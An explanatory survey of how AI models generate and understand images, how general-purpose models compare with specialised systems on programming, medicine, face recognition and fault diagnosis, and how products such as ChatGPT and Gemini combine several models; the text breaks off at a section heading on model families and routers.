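OpenAI's first DALL-E made pictures much as GPT-3 wrote sentences. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network to compress a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens. Each of the 1,024 tokens could take one of 8,192 values, like entries in a catalogue of small visual patterns. A matching decoder turned the tokens back into pixels.

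This compression reduces each image from 196,608 bytes of pixels to 1,664 bytes of tokens. The rebuilt pictures were usually recognisable but sometimes lost the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop front.

The researchers then trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters on 250 million captioned pictures. It received the caption's tokens followed by the picture's tokens and learned to predict each from the ones before it:

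*L* = ⅛ *L*(text) + ⅞ *L*(picture)

The researchers gave the picture loss more weight than the text loss because they were more interested in pictures. DALL-E made a picture by continuing the caption with 1,024 picture tokens, one at a time. The researchers generated 512 pictures for each caption and used a contrastive model to choose the best match. People judged DALL-E's picture more realistic than an earlier system's in 90% of comparisons, although DALL-E had not trained on the captions in that test.

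Meta's Chameleon, introduced in 2024, extended this approach to reading pictures as well as making them. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that Chameleon represented text, code and pictures as tokens and trained on about 10 trillion of them, starting from random parameters. It learned to predict the next token, whether that token represented text, code or part of a picture, so it could caption a picture, illustrate a text or write a document that mixed the two. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, gives this flexibility and a shared internal representation as the main advantages of training on all these kinds of data together. The drawback is that developers cannot simply add pictures to an existing language model.

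### Starting from noise

Diffusion models make pictures without turning them into tokens from a fixed catalogue. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise. For a picture **x**₀, the noisy version at step *t* is:

**x**ₜ = √*a*ₜ **x**₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) **ε**

Here **ε** is the noise, and *a*ₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as *t* increases, so less and less of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the step and usually a caption, *c*, and training minimises its squared error:

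*L* = E[‖**ε** − **ε̂**(**x**ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²]

The hat marks the network's estimate. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.6, *a*ₜ is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18. If the network estimates the noise as −0.4, the squared error is 0.01.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this many times. Every part of the picture can change at every step, whereas DALL-E could not change a token after generating it. Most modern versions save computation by working on a compressed picture, represented by continuous numbers rather than entries chosen from a catalogue.

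By 2022, diffusion models were producing markedly better pictures than earlier token-based models, according to *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). That paper introduced Parti, a token-based model from Google that matched the diffusion models. Parti scored 7.23 on FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, and the diffusion model Imagen scored 7.27 (lower is better). However, Parti's score was based on the best of 16 pictures generated for each caption.

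### Combining next-token prediction with diffusion

Next-token prediction suits text and diffusion suits pictures, so Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, trained one transformer to do both:

*L* = *L*(text) + *λL*(diffusion)

They set *λ* to 5. The model writes text one token at a time until it produces a marker for the start of a picture. The software then adds patches of pure noise, and the model cleans them up over many steps before it returns to writing. Text tokens attend only to what comes before them, but patches attend to every other patch in the same picture. When patches also attended only to what came before them, the FID score of a small version worsened from 20.3 to 61.3.

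The researchers compared this method with Chameleon's, using models with 7 billion parameters and the same amount of data. The last column shows how much compute Transfusion needed to match the result in the second column.

| Measure | Picture tokens (Chameleon) | Diffusion (Transfusion) | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions (accuracy) | 59.1% | 61.5% | 60% |
| Writing captions (overlap with human captions) | 18.0 | 27.2 | 22% |
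| Making pictures (FID, lower is better) | 29.6 | 16.8 | 3% |

The largest difference was in generating images, where a fixed set of tokens loses detail. Transfusion also did better on text, though both models learned text the same way. Zhou and colleagues suggested that image tokens may compete with text tokens in the model's output, or that diffusion may leave more of the network's capacity for language.

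BAGEL, an openly available model from 2025, can discuss a photograph and edit it, but keeps the two jobs more separate. Its developers built it from the language model Qwen2.5, according to *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025). *G²TR* (2026) reports that BAGEL has 14 billion parameters but uses only 7 billion at a time, with separate encoders and groups of parameters for understanding pictures and making them. The two groups share attention, so each can use information from the other.

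### Image generation in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI and Google have disclosed much less about their designs. When Google introduced Gemini in 2023, it said the models could produce pictures as discrete tokens, as DALL-E had done. In 2025 OpenAI described image generation in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning the model produces a picture piece by piece, and contrasted this with diffusion. Neither company gave the number of parameters or enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the method.

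More is known about the prices of their later products than about the design. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* gives the price of GPT Image 2 as $30 per million tokens of image output. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels costs $0.211 at high quality and $0.006 at low quality, or about 7,000 and 200 tokens. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) reports that Google also charges by the token for its image model. But a company could charge for a diffusion model in the same way, so these prices do not show how the models make pictures. Separate product names also do not show whether a picture comes from the same network as the conversation.

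These products can reason before they draw. GPT Image 2 can also search the web first, and Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes a setting that controls how much the newer model plans a scene. Such planning could help with a diagram that has many labelled parts, because the model has to work out the content before drawing it.

OpenAI claims that GPT Image 2 improved on small text, icons and crowded layouts, which image models had often got wrong. The Decoder also tried an awkward prompt, a horse riding an astronaut, and judged the result very good. One prompt is not enough to show how often the model fails, and OpenAI warned that results could be inconsistent above 2K resolution. Image models also have trouble with repeated editing. OpenAI released Images 2.5 with more precise editing in September 2026, and in November it advertised further gains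 in keeping characters and products the same between edits. That suggests the September version still changed things the user wanted to keep.

### Whether reading and making pictures help each other

A network may gain from learning both to read and to make images. To draw a bicycle correctly, a model has to represent how the frame, wheels and chain fit together, which should help it answer questions about bicycles. But training on different kinds of data can also cause interference, as training on different tasks can.

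Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with text, speech, pictures, code and molecules, using models with up to 30 billion parameters. They compared a model trained on two kinds of data with two separate models of the same size, each trained on one kind. Joint training gave a lower average loss when:

*C* > *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

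*C* is the most that training on both kinds of data together can lower the loss. The terms on the right are the increases in loss from sharing a network with *N* parameters and from having only *D* training tokens in total. Suppose *C* is 0.10 and these two terms are 0.08 and 0.05. Joint training then raises the loss by 0.03, and the two kinds of data compete. If a larger model and more data reduce the terms to 0.04 and 0.03, joint training lowers the loss by 0.03, which the researchers call synergy.

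For speech and text, the formula predicted that competition would end at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters on slightly more data, and it did better than the separate models. They did not run this test for pictures, so the result supports the general idea but not a particular threshold for pictures and text. Pictures may need a larger model, because the part of the loss that depends on model size fell more slowly for pictures than for any other single kind of data. Doubling the model's size reduced that part by about 9% for pictures, compared with 23% for code.

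In the Transfusion experiments, adding pictures to the training data made small models slightly worse at text. A model with 760 million parameters answered 53.7% of text questions correctly when trained on text alone. With the same amount of text plus pictures, it scored 51.7% using diffusion and 48.9% using Chameleon's method, although changes made to keep training stable caused part of the second drop. A larger version with 7.3 billion parameters scored 66.1%, while Llama 2, a text-only model of similar size trained on twice as much text, scored 66.3%. At that size, learning to make pictures did little or no harm to language ability, but it did not clearly improve it either.

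The type of training data makes these results harder to interpret. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2025 study of 457 models of text and pictures, and points out that nobody had isolated the effect of pairing each picture with matching text. Researchers often added text without pictures, which lowered the share of paired data and increased the total amount of data at the same time.

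A lower average loss also doesn't mean that one skill has improved another. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) reports that BAGEL gained new abilities as its joint training was scaled up. That doesn't show that joint training was necessary, because models trained for one purpose also gain abilities with scale.

More direct experiments teach a model one skill and measure the other. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to draw a flower people often give on Mother's Day. A model that can identify the flower as a carnation should draw one without being given the name. To rule out memorised pictures, the researchers taught new facts to the part of a model that handles understanding and tested whether the part that makes pictures could use them. They report flaws in how current models apply reasoning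 to the pictures they make, so a model that has learned a fact may still fail to draw it correctly.

*Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) found that extra training on understanding can strengthen the connection. It improved both image generation and editing in two base models, including BAGEL, without reducing their understanding. This is good evidence that understanding can help models make images, but only when developers train for it.

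Making images can also help a model read them, usually as an intermediate step. In *Reversing the Flow* (2026), a model given a picture and a question first makes a new version of the picture, for example with sharper details or a wider view, and then answers. The researchers report better perception across twelve benchmarks without further training. But a separate image editor might produce an equally useful picture, so the gain may come from the extra step rather than from using one network for both tasks.

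*Unify-Agent* (2026) offers another explanation. Its experiments with a BAGEL-style model suggest that making pictures can improve understanding, which the paper attributes partly to the model's two encodings of each picture. One preserves colour, texture and fine structure, and the other represents what the picture shows. In principle, a model that only answered questions could also use both encodings.

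The results also vary between tasks. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which most unified models got more individual steps right when they made pictures as part of their reasoning. The paper itself uses problems of controlled difficulty to find out when making pictures helps and what limits the benefit.

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (September 2026) still described the basic question as unresolved. Its tests include the most useful comparison for a developer, between one combined model and two separate models that pass pictures and text to each other. The researchers also redesigned their combined model to process the pictures it reads in the same branch as language and the pictures it makes in a specialised branch, which again partly separates the two jobs.

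## 2023 to 2026: general-purpose models compared with specialised ones

By 2023 general-purpose models could attempt many jobs that companies already had specialised software for, so researchers began comparing the two. General-purpose models have since overtaken specialised ones in programming and mathematics contests. Specialised software has kept a large lead in face recognition, while in medicine results vary between studies as to which performs better.

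In these studies, "specialised" can mean a small network trained for one task, a copy of a language model fine-tuned on medical text, or a product that combines a language model with a collection of medical literature. A good result for one of these is only weak evidence that the others perform well.

### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI compared a specialised programming system with a more general successor in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The specialised system, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students with six problems. OpenAI built it from o1, a general reasoning model, by adding reinforcement learning on programming problems. Its researchers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

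1. They split each problem into its separately scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Software ran the programs on test inputs that the model had also written, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs.
3. It ranked the groups using a learned measure of quality and the number of failed tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest part.

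The later model, o3, had more reinforcement learning but none of these contest-specific steps. It learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one. The researchers generated 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation.

They also estimated each model's rating on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests.

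| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad points (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – |
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the selection procedure | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The hand-built procedure helped o1-ioi, but o3 did much better without it. When allowed to submit 10,000 programs per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, and a gold medal required about 360. This means o1-ioi could already write enough good programs for a gold medal but had trouble choosing them.

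OpenAI ran the comparison itself and tested o3 after the contest, although it checked that the problems were not in the training data. o3 also had more training, so its lead doesn't show that the hand-built procedure had become useless. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used similar grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, an openly available general model, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Hand-built methods can therefore still improve a given model's results, though a later model may not need them.

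Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model scored 35 points on that year's problems, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental reasoning model.

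The two years had different problems, so the scores are not directly comparable. AlphaProof also had an advantage that the scores don't measure. A program could check every step of its formal proofs, while people had to grade the proofs written in ordinary language.

### Medical and financial language models

In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model fine-tuned for medicine, held the best results on several sets of medical exam questions. GPT-4 had no special medical training. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested whether better prompts could make up for this. Their method, called Medprompt, has three parts:

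- **Worked examples.** GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for questions in a training set, and software discards any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.
- **Similar questions.** For each new question, the software puts the five most similar training questions in the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning.
- **Repeated answers.** GPT-4 answers five times, with the choices in a different order each time, and the software takes the most common answer. This reduces any tendency to favour a particular position in the list.

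The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4, five fixed examples | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 81.4 | 86.5 | 90.2 |
| Indian medical entrance questions (MedMCQA) | 72.4 | 72.3 | 79.1 |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 75.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA when given a simple prompt and higher when given an elaborate one. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions while they developed the elaborate prompting method, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest, so they had probably not fitted the prompts to the test. Some of the questions could still have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI.

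GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 also came from different base models, so the comparison does not show how much medical training helped. Jeong (2024) tested this in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing ten medical language models with the general models they were made from. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7% and statistically tied in the rest. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers optimised the prompts for both kinds of model. Otherwise, a prompt that suited only the medical version could have given it a false advantage.

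Other studies have found a benefit from medical training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than their base models. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in that comparison. Medical training can improve a model and still leave it behind a newer general one. In the multilingual test *HealMed* (2026), the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 61.3% on one set of questions, about the same as the general model DeepSeek-V3 (60.9%) and roughly 10 points below Claude Sonnet 5.

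Exam questions favour broad knowledge and reasoning, which general models get from pretraining. Specialised systems did better at marking exact pieces of text. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had an F1 score of 71.3 at finding disease names in research text, compared with 90.0 for the best system. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that were correct. GPT-4 is an old model now, so this gap may have narrowed.

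The best-known specialised model in finance was BloombergGPT, which had 50 billion parameters and trained on both financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reports that BloombergGPT clearly outperformed existing models on financial tasks. Those models did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month as BloombergGPT. The results were evidence that financial text could help a model of BloombergGPT's size, but they did not show that it would beat the strongest general model.

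### AI tools for doctors

By 2025 many doctors were using specialised products such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions and cites medical sources. These products also use language models, so comparing them with ChatGPT or Claude mainly tests the value of their medical sources and product design.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models on 1,000 test items. The general-purpose models did better. The version published in *Nature Medicine* used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

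In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the first version thought the high scores of general-purpose models might be real, but found fundamental flaws in the study's design and conclusions.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues reached the opposite result with 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. They gave 149 doctors pairs of answers to questions in the doctors' own specialties, without naming the tools. Each tool's "win difference" is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over its three rivals. The table gives the results when doctors saw only the text, without citations.

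| Tool | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Many comparisons were ties. On accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. Doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, which may partly explain why it came last.

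OpenEvidence also supplied the main questions and ran the survey, which it emailed to 12,000 doctors. Only 1.2% completed the evaluation. These are serious weaknesses, although independent researchers analysed the results with the tools' names hidden. Doctors who did not use OpenEvidence also preferred it, but by a smaller margin. On questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1. Its own users and questions may therefore have increased its advantage, but they do not fully explain it.

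Smaller studies have produced mixed results. In *Battle of the Bots*, 15 tools answered 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, ranked highest, with two other general models close behind. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models in Primary Care Diagnostics* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used 150 invented consultations in Polish. A clinical system called Doctorina had the best diagnostic scores, but Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead in planning medical tests and treatment.

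Whether patients do better matters more to a hospital, but Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports a lack of independent and real-world evidence on this.

### Face recognition

The results for faces are much clearer. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave openly available multimodal models two photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. The six collections of photographs each had equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, the best multimodal model, with two versions of a dedicated face network.

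| Test | Qwen2-VL-7B | Face network, synthetic training data | Face network, real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and web photographs (LFW) | 93.28% | 98.27% | 99.83% |
| Photographs taken 30 years apart (AgeDB-30) | 66.03% | 90.40% | 98.28% |
| Different head positions (CPLFW) | 75.28% | 85.60% | 92.08% |
| Average of all six tests | 81.10% | 92.81% | 97.31% |

On average, Qwen2-VL-7B made about seven times as many mistakes as the better dedicated network. Its score on LFW, the first test in the table, was also below the 97.35% that DeepFace reached in 2014, although the two studies prepared the photographs differently.

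Larger models were not reliably better. The 38-billion-parameter version of one model averaged 72.55%, compared with 72.10% for the 8-billion version, and in another family the 32-billion version did worse than the 7-billion one. Fine-tuning helped only a little. FaceLLM-8B averaged 73.99%, less than 2 points above the 8-billion-parameter model in the family it was based on.

The researchers also tested the models on RFW, a collection with four demographic groups. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 76.68% on the white group and 60.40% on the African group. The dedicated network trained on real data scored between 97.73% and 99.33% on all four groups. It may have had an unfair advantage, since it had trained on MS-Celeb, which other researchers had used to build RFW. But the network trained on synthetic data also beat every multimodal model on each group.

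Accuracy on balanced pairs understates the problem for a passport gate, which must almost never accept the wrong person. In the earlier tests by Öztürk and colleagues, only four models gave scores fine-grained enough to set a threshold with a false-match rate of 0.1%. If a model gives its top score of 100 to 2% of pairs that show different people, any threshold that accepts matches at all will accept at least that 2%. The best dedicated algorithms have error rates below 1% even at a false-match rate of 0.01%.

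Licence restrictions kept Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing commercial models, so their results do not cover the strongest models of 2026. Narayan, VS and Patel (2025) included the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *FaceXBench* and found much room for improvement. Their test used multiple-choice questions on many face-related tasks, so its scores are not comparable with those of dedicated face-recognition algorithms.

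### Finding faults from sensor readings

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) compared seven language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a specialised model at diagnosing faults in a simulated chemical plant. It tested the language models on 150 runs, each of which was either normal or had one of five faults. They received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables, along with descriptions of the equipment and possible faults. The specialised model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled runs of the same simulated plant.

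Kim also tested whether the language models could use the specialist's diagnosis.

| Method | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.7% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Language models given the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% |
| The same, with a reminder of the model's own first diagnosis | 72.2% |
| Choosing the right source whenever either was correct | 92.8% |

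The specialist's diagnosis raised the language models' average by almost 13 points, but a plant operator would have done better to use the specialist alone. In 295 cases, the specialist was right where the language model had been wrong, yet the models did not adopt the correct diagnosis in 140 of them. They switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 15 of 99 cases.

The models differed greatly in how they treated the specialist's advice. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted almost all the corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct diagnoses when the specialist disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct diagnoses and accepted none of the corrections. More reasoning improved the models' own diagnoses, but did not clearly make a model and the specialist together better than the stronger of the two alone.

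Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes for the experiment to be useful, so a better classifier might have had a larger lead. The last row of the table also depends on that choice, and it is an upper limit calculated using the correct answers. No actual system reached it.

The form of the data may be part of the difficulty. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025), language models worked best with summary statistics and struggled to adjust their predictions over repeated cycles of faults. Fine-tuning can help a model read such data. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model with only 2 billion parameters correctly classified 31 of 38 recordings of engine faults, but the test was so small that each recording changes the score by 2.6 percentage points.

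Researchers have also pretrained models on large collections of measurements over time from many kinds of sensor. These models could recognise patterns in the readings without converting them to text first. They would be general across sensors but unable to hold a conversation, and they too would have to beat simple classifiers trained on data from the particular machine.

### Protein structure and weather

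A chatbot is a poor substitute for AlphaFold or for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, because their outputs differ so much from ordinary text. GraphCast divides the world into a grid of about a million points and predicts 227 values at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for a total of roughly 235 million numbers per forecast step. Even at one token per number, a chatbot's output would have to be more than 20,000 times as long as a long answer of 10,000 tokens.

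A protein structure is much smaller. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, excluding hydrogen, so describing their positions takes about 7,200 numbers, three for each atom. A language model could write that many, but the positions have to fit together in three dimensions. AlphaFold directly processes relationships between pairs of amino acids, and it learned from a large database of experimentally determined structures.

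A general-purpose model can still help with this work by running AlphaFold and explaining the result. The predicted structure is as accurate as when AlphaFold is used alone, but the language model may misread the output when explaining it. The models in Kim's experiment made a similar mistake when they ignored correct diagnoses.

### Why the results differ

Programming and mathematics suit language models well because the answers are text and the web contains enormous amounts of code and worked mathematics. Software can also check many of the answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a very large number of problems.

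Faces are common on the web too, but the accompanying text rarely helps a model learn to tell one person from another. A caption such as "a smiling woman in a red coat" could describe many women. A dedicated face network trains on many photographs labelled by identity, so it learns to ignore age, lighting and expression. The amount of data on a subject therefore matters less than whether the data contain the distinction the task requires.

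This may also explain the chemical plant results. The language models worked from written definitions of the faults, while the logistic regression learned from labelled examples of how each fault changed the readings. When labelled examples are available and there are few possible answers, even a simple classifier can be hard to beat. A general-purpose model is more useful when nobody has collected examples, or when each case is different.

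A model that does a task fairly well may still be less accurate or slower than the task requires. To search a million stored faces, a dedicated network processes the new photograph once and compares its embedding with the million on file. Each comparison takes about a thousand operations if the embeddings have 512 numbers. A multimodal model used as in the tests above would have to process a million pairs of photographs. With 7 billion parameters and 500 tokens per pair, it would need about 7 trillion operations for each pair. The amount of computation matters much less when a doctor has one difficult question.

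### The arguments over general and specialised models

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for general methods in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly made quick progress by building human knowledge into their systems, but that methods based on search and learning overtook those systems as computers became faster. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The progress from o1-ioi to o3 fits this pattern closely, since further training replaced most of a human-designed procedure.

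Sutton's argument is about methods, however, and a general method can produce a specialised model. AlphaZero, for example, was a general method, but each of its networks played only one game. The face networks also learned their features from data, so their lead over multimodal models isn't evidence against Sutton. His essay gives a reason to expect learned systems to beat hand-written rules, but not to expect one model to be best at everything.

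Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia, in *Does one large model rule them all?*, predict that specialised systems will do the most valuable work, while general models handle the many smaller tasks that nobody has time to build software for. They reason that companies will keep improving a valuable product, and that each improvement will make it more specialised. In their example, a self-driving car company might add a general model to its existing software, find mistakes that occur only in driving, and develop special components to correct them.

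This is plausible for driving, where speed and reliability matter a great deal. The prediction has held up less well for programming, another of their examples of valuable work. OpenAI merged its coding model into its main line with GPT-5.4, and the merged model was about as good at coding as the specialised one and better at office work. Raghu and colleagues could fairly reply that they were predicting specialised *systems*, and that a programming product still has its own tools and interface. OpenEvidence would then support their prediction too, but the prediction would no longer be much help in judging which kind of model will be most accurate.

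Kerry and Mishra also expect both kinds of AI to continue. They collected more than 20,000 tasks from a public database of AI results and found active research in areas such as robotics and medical imaging that have little to do with language. This is good evidence that AI research is varied, but it doesn't show that a specialised model is better at each task. They also cite surveys suggesting that businesses increasingly use generative tools for jobs such as face recognition. The tests above give businesses a strong reason to check these tools' accuracy before switching.

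The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus prefers specialised systems mainly for safety. In a passage reposted as *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he cites AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software as systems that are much more limited in what they do. His argument could hold even for tasks where a general-purpose model is more accurate.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company Nvidia, makes a different case for specialisation. It proposes using small language models, generally with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for most of the work that agents do. An agent may call a model thousands of times for simple tasks, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, that use very few of a large model's abilities. The paper suggests recording these calls, grouping similar ones and fine-tuning a small model for each group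 on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A large model would remain available for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning.

The main objection, based on scaling laws, is that if larger models of the same generation are better at language in general, they should also be better at each narrow task. The paper replies that scaling studies do not compare a large general model with a small one fine-tuned for the task, and that agents can divide difficult work into simpler steps. This is a reasonable reply for repetitive tasks with plenty of examples. The result for the fine-tuned engine model is consistent with it, although that test did not include a large general model.

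Jeong's medical results are a warning about how to specialise, because most of the models trained further on medical text gained little. The Nvidia proposal is narrower, since it would train the small model on the exact task it later has to do. The Nvidia paper cites Toolformer as a small model that outperformed GPT-3 by using tools, but GPT-3 remained well ahead on trivia.

Small models also depend on large ones more than the title of the paper suggests. Some of its strongest examples are small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on answers from the much larger R1. The method the paper proposes would also train small models mostly on records of a large model's work. A company would then need the large model to do the task while the company collected examples, and again whenever the task changed.

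## 2023 to 2026: how general-purpose models are deployed

By late 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products each combined a general-purpose model with several narrower ones. The general-purpose model usually handled text and code, and could often take in pictures and sound. Separately named models generated most of the pictures, speech and video.

### What a product name covers

The model that answers a ChatGPT user depends on the user's plan and chosen setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, paying customers got GPT-6 Sol or the newer GPT-6.2 for most questions, while the Pro setting used GPT-6 Astra. The page lists GPT-5.6 Luna for the Free and low-cost Go plans, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* had announced GPT-6 Luna for them in October.

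The table shows which models do the other jobs in ChatGPT and Gemini.

| Job | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Text and code | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families | Gemini 4 family |
| Web search | Tool called by a model | Tool called by a model |
| Live voice conversation | GPT-Live-1.1 | Gemini 3.8 Live |
| Pictures | ChatGPT Images | Nano Banana 2.1 |
| Video | Not offered, as of March 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
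| Music | – | Lyria 3 |

ChatGPT's picture entry comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and its video entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Most of the Gemini column comes from Google's list of models for cloud customers, but the consumer app may use other versions. The app makes video with an Omni model, which Android Authority reports replaced an older model called Veo. It makes music with Lyria 3, according to Google's *Explore our latest AI products and features*.

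Companies have built general-purpose models that accept more kinds of media than they produce. TecAdmin (2026), a website for programmers, reports that all the Gemini 4 models accept text, pictures, sound and video, but that Gemini 4 Carbon, the most capable, cannot make pictures or sound. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 accepts text and pictures but returns only text. It can still produce a chart by writing a program that draws one.

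Meta uses the name Muse for both an AI agent and a family of models. The smallest model, Muse Ember, takes in text, pictures, sound and video. Meta built it for tasks that agents repeat all day, such as extracting information and calling tools, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

Products with different names can also run on the same underlying model, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 do. Mythos has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has approved.

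### How several models handle one request

ChatGPT's voice feature has gone from using several models to using one, and then back to several. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs. The first turned the user's speech into text, sent the text to a language model and turned the reply back into speech. This was slow, and information could get lost between the models, such as a worried tone of voice that the transcript did not record.

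The second design, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in and produced sound. It was faster, but it waited for silence before replying, so it sometimes interrupted people who had only paused.

GPT-Live, introduced in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or call a tool. For a question that needs a search or longer reasoning, it passes the work to another model and keeps the conversation going until the result arrives. At launch that other model was GPT-5.5. By September it could be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. OpenAI can therefore improve these answers without retraining the voice model.

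A request for a picture also passes through several models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes these steps:

1. A language model checks whether the request breaks OpenAI's rules.
2. A separate safety model checks the text and any pictures the user has supplied.
3. The image model makes the picture.
4. The safety model checks the result before the user sees it.

Developers can make such chains themselves. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* suggests making a still picture with the first model and animating it with the second.

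### Model families and routers

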